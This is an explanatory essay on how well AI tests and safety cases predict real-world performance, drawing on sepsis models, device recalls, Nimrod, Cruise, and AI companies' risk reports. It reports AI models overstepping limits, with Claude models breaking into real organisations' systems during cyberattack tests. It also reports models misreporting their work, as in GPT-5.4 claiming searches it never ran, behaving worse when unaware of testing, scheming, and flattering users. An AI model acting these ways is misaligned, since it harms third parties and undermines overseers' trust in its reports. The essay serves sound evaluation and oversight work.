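| Version | Where outsiders checked it | Epic's AUC | Outsiders' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2, tuned locally | The same four health systems | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2, not tuned | Tufts, one result per hospital stay | 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 |
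| 2, not tuned | Tufts, one result per hour | none reported | 0.62 |

Epic's tests predicted the AUC of the second version of its sepsis model quite well, but a good AUC didn't make the alerts accurate. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

The last two rows of the table describe the same model and patients. Evaluating by hospital stay uses a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms earlier in the stay. Nurses have to answer those alarms too, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. By this measure, the model produced 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do in some form, the AUC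 fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. If tests predict performance in use, devices that were clinically tested should have fewer problems later.

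*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty.

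About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Newer devices could inflate that share, because one cleared in 2023 hadn't had time for a recall in its fifth year. Lee and colleagues allowed for the different follow-up times when they estimated the timing of each device's first recall, and the first year still had the highest recall rate. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, another 3.1% in the next two years combined, and 1.7% in the two after that. One would expect this pattern if devices reach the market with faults that early use reveals.

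The link with missing validation is less certain. Lee and colleagues relied on public reports, so a manufacturer that tested its device privately would count as not having tested it. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank when they adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Hardware seemed to matter more, since manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

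Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, though, because they also adjusted for safety problems reported after release. If skipping the clinical study leaves a fault undetected, and reports of that fault lead to the recall, adjusting for the reports hides part of the harm from skipping the study.

Neither study can show that testing prevented recalls, since careful manufacturers may both test more and build better devices. A buyer can still treat missing validation as a warning, whether or not testing itself prevents recalls.

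### Tests of the wrong thing

Epic's first test was nominally about predicting sepsis, but it partly measured whether the model could tell that a clinician had already recognised it. Many tests of language models have a similar problem with what psychologists call *construct validity*, the degree to which a test score is evidence about the quality the tester wants to measure.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. In 17% of the benchmarks, at least some questions were drawn at random from a defined set. The rule of three assumes random sampling, so a run with no failures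 on most of these benchmarks couldn't support a claim about a failure rate.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on AIME and still fail on larger numbers, so a developer who used it to measure general mathematical reasoning would overestimate the model.

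A buyer can partly check a test's validity by comparing it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard requirements. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose the retailer ranks five agents by a vendor's "refund accuracy" score. If that ranking closely matches the agents' ranking on a general reading test but barely matches their ranking on the retailer's own refund cases, the score probably measures reading ability rather than refund accuracy.

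The reviewed benchmarks come from academic papers published up to 2024. A vendor's private test could be much better or much worse than these, and the retailer would have to see some of the questions to tell which.

### Tests on the wrong inputs

A valid test can still mislead a buyer whose users differ from those in the test. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Epic's first version did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version still needed very different thresholds, 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

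The proportion of real cases also matters. At Michigan, the second version flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and about 17% of those without it, and 4.1% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis. The share of flagged patients who really had it was therefore:

(0.041 × 0.60) / (0.041 × 0.60 + 0.959 × 0.17) ≈ 13%

If a developer had tested the same model on a set in which half the patients had sepsis, the figure would have been 78%.

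A refund vendor has good reason to build a test like that, because fraud is rare and a random sample would contain very little of it. The vendor can correct the result with the same formula if it knows how common fraud is at the retailer. But before launch, the retailer knows only about the fraud its employees caught.

### Models that recognise a test

Epic's model can't tell whether anybody is checking its scores. A language model sometimes can, and it may then behave differently.

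Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about this while working or whether they act on the thought.

Some models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared cases in which a model showed signs of recognising a test with cases in which it didn't. One model, QwQ-32B, went ahead with the task in 16% of the "aware" cases and 39% of the others. The aware cases also included more hypothetical scenarios, which may explain part of the gap.

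A better experiment changes the model's awareness of being tested and keeps the scenario the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by altering its internal activity to suppress that awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to encourage it. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research also found that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour.

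Other results are more reassuring. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not. The paper also cites a study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

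The effect therefore looks real in some models and small or absent in many others, and buyers can't tell from a test score which kind of model they have. Some developers now look for warning signs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested when it is in a safety test and when it is in live use. The rates were similar except on one test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

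The retailer can make its tests realistic more easily than people who test for catastrophes can. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably suspect that it is being tested. Refund requests are ordinary, and the retailer can copy real ones. It should still avoid obvious clues, such as a customer named "Test User" with order number 0001.

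### Tests that weren't set up as described

A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse, because it may conclude that its actions will have no consequences. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, describes four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission. An outside partner had built the tests, in which the models had to attack fictional targets. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

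Anyone reviewing those tests on paper would have thought they were isolated. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. But by September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic reran parts of the test from the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

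Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its usual audits before release. It has since simulated the worst incident. In the simulation, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the result is weak evidence of what they would do to a real target. Anthropic describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in deployment as an open research problem.

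The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack and the product has safeguards that these tests left out. The retailer should worry more about the configuration error. Before the retailer tests a refund agent, one of its engineers should try to send a refund to a real card and confirm that the attempt fails, rather than trust a document that describes the payment system as a dummy.

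### Tests that did predict field results

Like the second Epic model, another sepsis tool performed much as expected. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department alert whose developers set targets in advance of catching 80% of cases and wrongly flagging about 7.2% of other patients. In use, the alert caught 76% of cases and raised fewer false alarms than they had allowed for.

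The best evidence on language models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replay only one step of a conversation, which avoids the problem that keeps the retailer from replaying whole conversations with a new agent. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and grade that reply for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast, which they check after release by grading live replies in the same way.

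The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, and where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay got the direction of the change right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. Across all the categories, replay was right 84% of the time.

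Forecast and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale), but a forecaster who assumed that nothing would change might also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are probably always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than that assumption, though it did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more.

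The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. Differences between the test software and the live software caused most of the biggest errors, and without them the worst would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked for contributed much less.

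Replay also made the test much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the ordinary test conversations as tests but only 5.4% of the real ones. It labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

The tests behind these successes closely resembled actual use. Epic's second version was trained on data from each hospital's own past patients and used a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. OpenAI used recent conversations with its own users. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. OpenAI and the developers of the emergency-department alert also committed to numerical predictions that live results could prove wrong.

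The retailer could use this method to replay 10,000 of last month's requests. It would have to restore each order record to its state when the customer wrote. Otherwise the agent would have access to the record that an employee had already paid the refund, which is the same problem as with the antibiotics. If the replay predicted 100 wrongful refunds a day and was off by OpenAI's average factor of 1.75, the actual number would be about 57 or 175 a day. That is accurate enough to decide whether to launch, but not to set an insurance premium.

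Like other tests, replay is weak on rare failures, and it would miss any new kind of fraud that people invent for the agent.

For common errors, the retailer can ask the vendor to forecast the live error rate in writing before launch, and to show how its earlier forecasts for other customers compared with the rates those customers measured. A vendor whose last five forecasts were all within a factor of two of the measured rate gives the retailer more reason to trust its test than a vendor that ran ten times as many test conversations but never compared its forecasts with live results.

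## Do safety cases find faults or defend decisions?

When the refund vendor wrote its safety case, a reviewer noticed that the model's supplier could change the model without warning, and the vendor fixed the problem. People who favour safety cases expect them to expose such faults often. Supporters of testing, and some safety engineers, expect them to do so rarely, because a vendor that wants to sell its agent will collect reasons to call it safe and stop looking once it has enough.

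The refund vendor is invented, so its success can't settle the matter. The best-documented real example ended in disaster.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod maritime reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

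BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE concluded that the aircraft was safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found that it had wasted the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

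BAE had left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with. Officials still signed off the safety case as complete during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

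The review blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of three, 30 years without a fire of this kind is consistent with a rate of one every ten years, even if nothing about the aircraft changes. But the Nimrods were getting older and being used more heavily, and people had come to accept their fuel leaks as normal.

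Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the argument. A few years earlier, a former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

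Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" if people use them properly, and the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The Nimrod accident shows how badly a safety case can fail but not how often this happens, because inquiries follow accidents and nobody holds one when a safety case prevents a fire.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to support a claim tend to notice the evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will probably succeed whether or not it is. Leveson would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

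A flaw in the refund agent's safety case illustrates her point. The vendor argued that fraud would cost at most $20,000 a month because the retailer had never recorded more than 100 fraudulent requests in a month. Past fraud is a natural place to look for evidence that losses will be small. A reviewer looking for faults would instead ask how fraud could cost $500,000 a month. At $200 each, it would take 2,500 successful requests, or about 83 a day, which is less than 1% of the agent's daily requests. One fraudster with a script and a list of stolen accounts could send them all.

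One reply from defenders of safety cases is that they should argue from hazards. Haddon-Cave endorsed the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should say where more work is needed. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases. A new name probably wouldn't have helped much, since BAE listed hazards but left many of them open.

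Another reply is to require the developer to record and answer every serious doubt, as Assurance 2.0 does. This helps if the doubts are good. A vendor that wants to look thorough can write down 50 easy doubts and refute them all, so the retailer should pay more attention to the doubts that made the vendor change something.

I find independent challenge the most convincing reply. Kelly warns that writing a safety case and criticising one take different skills, and that the second is often missing. But a reviewer who starts with the finished argument may follow its author's line of thought. She would do better to list the ways the agent could lose money before reading the vendor's list.

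Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of what both people missed. Suppose the vendor lists 20 hazards, the reviewer lists 15, and ten appear on both lists. The vendor found ten of the reviewer's 15, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all the hazards, there are about 30 in total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together, the two people found 25 hazards, so about five are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two people work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both will think of the obvious hazards, so the number missing is probably higher than five.

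### How little anyone has measured

None of this establishes whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for AI, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Leveson's objection also rests on indirect evidence. The existence of confirmation bias doesn't show how many faults it hides in a typical safety case, or whether her alternative finds more of them.

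Accident statistics are unlikely to settle whether safety cases find faults or defend decisions. Suppose an industry averages two major accidents per decade, and safety cases would halve that. It would still have a 41% chance of one accident or none in a decade without safety cases, and a 26% chance of two or more with them. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they also get new managers, rules and a new regulator, so a later fall in accidents could have several causes.

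Refund agents would be much easier to study because they make mistakes every day. A group of retailers could require safety cases from 20 of their 40 vendors, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' wrongful refunds and refusals six months later. Nobody seems to have run a trial like this for any AI product.

### Cruise

In April 2023, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, reported that over its first million driverless miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. A crash a few months later exposed omissions in these safety claims.

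On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic.

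Cruise's percentages may well have been correct, because one more crash makes little difference to a rate measured over a million miles. They didn't cover what the car should do after hitting someone. Pulling over makes a second collision less likely, but it's dangerous if someone is under the car. An engineer who started from that hazard would have asked how the car could rule it out before moving. Cruise never published its full safety case, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers considered that question.

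California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise hadn't initially shown it footage of the dragging. Cruise replied it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the video for regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis.

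A regulator reviewing a safety case has to rely on the company for much of the evidence. Even a well-structured argument won't help if employees show the regulator a video and wait to see whether the regulator notices the worst few seconds, rather than pointing them out.

### Anthropic's risk report

AI companies' closest equivalent to a published safety case is probably a risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers catastrophic risks rather than ordinary product failures, but an outside group has examined it in unusual detail. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out.

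Anthropic breaks its argument into eight numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Two others are that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. These specifics give critics much more to challenge than a general assurance would.

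In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

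Even when a conclusion is probably right, the reasons for it matter because they determine how long it stays right. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. If there's a 1% chance that the model is capable enough and a 1% to 50% chance that it's badly misaligned, the combined risk is between 0.01% and 0.5%. If the chance of sufficient capability rises to 80%, the range becomes 0.8% to 40%. These figures are invented and treat the two chances as independent. An argument that relies on limited capability can fail quickly as models improve, and Anthropic itself warns that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

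METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider could have checked every step of the published argument and still trusted the monitoring too much.

The review had limits too. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusions during the company's review of their draft.

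METR had much more access for two papers it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was at least free to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

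A refund vendor could reasonably ask for similar terms, since publishing its fraud checks would help fraudsters. The retailer should insist that the reviewer sees everything and is allowed to say whether the unpublished parts changed her mind.

Outside criticism seems to have changed what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and assessed both the original and a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. METR (2026) also found that the February report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It's less clear whether such criticism affects which models Anthropic uses. The October review assessed the risk as of July, so it came too late to affect any decision Anthropic made before then.

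### What alignment safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases for advanced AI, which they call "alignment safety cases", with established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They think much of the research on these cases uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method.

Their main complaint is that an alignment safety case is typically made once a model is finished, and argues that tests found nothing too dangerous in it. In aviation, engineers start the case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the last aircraft is retired. An airliner is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

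They also find that developers define hazards inconsistently. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. In established practice, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and the developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A company that screens out everything below the catastrophic threshold can miss a small problem that is an early sign of a large one.

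The third omission is residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has done what it can. Under British practice, the developer reduces each risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it's worth. A named risk owner then accepts what is left or pays for more work. The Nimrod's open hazards needed an owner like this. For the refund agent, a manager at the retailer would have to sign a statement accepting, say, 50 wrongful refusals a day, and most managers would ask questions before signing.

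A good reply to the complaint about timing is that aircraft engineers know what most of their design decisions do, whereas AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model. Records of careful decisions would therefore show that the developer tried to make the model safe, but not that it was safe. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older fields won't work well for AI. Their criticism better supports asking for extra evidence than giving testing less weight.

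They show what they want with a reworked example. The top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Beneath it are two hazardous events. One is that the model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing different aims. The rest of the case is an argument that controls during development, at deployment and afterwards keep each event in check.

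This makes gaps easier to see, because a developer with evidence from deployment but none from training would have an empty branch. But the example has some of the faults it was meant to correct. Its top claim is absolute, which McDermid and Kelly advised against. Its evidence comes from published research, so developers would have to replace nearly all of it with results for their own model. It also covers only two of many possible hazardous events, as Feakins and colleagues say, so even completing both branches couldn't support the top claim.

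Their treatment of residual risk also shows how a safety case can hide a doubt. They cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But those organisations also found that models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test. A developer that recorded "under 1%" as the residual risk would be accepting a figure that might not apply in use. A reviewer should record that doubt alongside the test result before anyone signs off on the risk.

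### Would a safety case change a company's mind?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He worries, much as Leveson does, that writing a safety case puts researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He also doubts that companies could make a strong case for very capable models within a few years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they couldn't. He expects safety cases to have only a small influence on companies, especially the less responsible ones.

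Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing bad safety cases, and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They may be right about the method, but they don't answer his point about incentives. A company in a hurry can still write a bad safety case, and its customer may accept it, as BAE's did.

Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, expects them to help mostly by making the researchers who write them think more clearly. Working on them made him take failures more seriously when they are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Yet he thinks publishing a full safety case takes more work than it's worth, and he too prefers risk reports for now. Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about using safety cases in regulation, because they put the burden of proof on the developer and can adapt as the technology changes. Buck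 Shlegeris, another safety researcher, thinks the field spends too much time on expensive methods that companies would adopt only under much stronger political pressure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. Companies rarely make structured claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and when models score well on alignment benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether training simply taught them to do well on those benchmarks. She wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence first.

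Recent events give Greenblatt's doubts some support. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after several incidents in which models misbehaved. Real failures seem to have prompted this costly change more than any written argument did. Still, written reports can reveal facts that a company would rather not advertise. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run millions of contractors' conversations for months without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

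### When a case has exposed a fault

The clearest recent example came from preparing evidence for a reviewer. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

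Anthropic found the fourth incident before METR had criticised anything, because it had to hand over the raw records. If it had supplied only a summary of its first search, the incident would have stayed hidden. In the sepsis treatment example, the researchers found their model's dangerous dose changes because they had checked for that hazard. They could also still retrain the model, whereas an outside review that arrives after release can usually correct only the document.

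The Nimrod's safety case met one of these conditions because it listed the fatal hazard, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft acted on it. The retailer can reduce the risk of a listed hazard being ignored by having the vendor put every open hazard on the first page and requiring the manager who switches on the agent to sign beside each one. The employees who handle disputed refunds should see the list before the manager does.

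The retailer should also ask what the vendor changed in the product because of the safety case. If the vendor changed nothing, the agent may have been excellent from the start, but more likely the vendor had already decided to sell it and wrote the safety case afterwards.

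## How long does the evidence stay valid?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. People who favour certifying the organisation consider this reasonable because a company's habits change slowly and auditors return every year. People who favour testing think a test result applies to one configuration and expires when that configuration changes. Supporters of safety cases would keep the argument and revise it, and people who judge a system by its results would keep measuring them. Those who would rely on the AI less point out that a payment limit works the same way whichever model is in use.

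A lot can change after the retailer switches on its refund agent:

| What changes | Example | Who knows at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the language model with a newer one | The supplier, and perhaps the vendor |
| Instructions | The vendor tells the agent to keep its replies short | The vendor |
| Tools | The agent gets access to couriers' tracking data | The vendor and the retailer |
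| Permissions | The retailer raises the $200 limit for Christmas | The retailer |
| Serving infrastructure | The supplier moves some requests to different servers | The supplier |
| Users | Fraudsters share a sentence that gets refunds | The fraudsters |
| The world | A courier goes bankrupt and thousands of parcels vanish | Everybody, though few would think of the agent |

The vendor's certificate could stay valid through all of these changes, even though each one would make the 3,000 test conversations less informative. Nobody at the retailer would know about most of the changes.

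### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

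The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while but had no release test for it. It released the update because it gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the impressions of a few expert testers.

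The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn them.

OpenAI had tested the new version, so the evidence was recent, but the tests had not kept up with how people were using the product. OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery does more harm to somebody deciding whether to leave a marriage than to somebody looking for a recipe. The refund agent could have the same problem if customers started sending photographs of damaged goods and the vendor's test contained only text. The vendor could rerun that test after every update and keep getting a good score, even if the agent handled photographs badly.

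OpenAI said it would block releases over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small. The promise to announce updates matters most to a buyer like the retailer, which can't retest after a change it hasn't heard about. Testing on a fixed schedule is a poor substitute, because the flattering version was live for only about five days and quarterly tests like AIUC-1's would probably have missed it.

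### Faults under an unchanged model

A retailer that retested after every announcement would still miss unannounced faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

Starting August 5, the first fault sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made this much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden it,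 but Anthropic deleted that workaround because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem.

Users complained about the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. The tests missed them partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to read the conversations that had gone wrong.

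A small fault of this kind barely changes the average error rate. Suppose the refund agent normally gets 2% of requests wrong, but gets 10% wrong when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.06%. A test of 2,000 requests would produce about 41 errors instead of 40, and chance alone often moves the count by six. If 16% were misrouted, the overall rate would be 3.3%, or about 66 errors, which the retailer would notice if it ran the test that day. Some customers would also get many more errors than the average suggests, because Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

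The refund vendor's software checks the model's version label before each request, but that check would have passed throughout because the model was still Sonnet 4. Misrouting also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two refund agents with identical models and instructions could have performed differently, so a test report should state which service ran the model.

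Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. That would help with server faults, but the next problems were in the product built around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes that affected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and two related products. Customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a buyer who tested it that way would have missed the problems.

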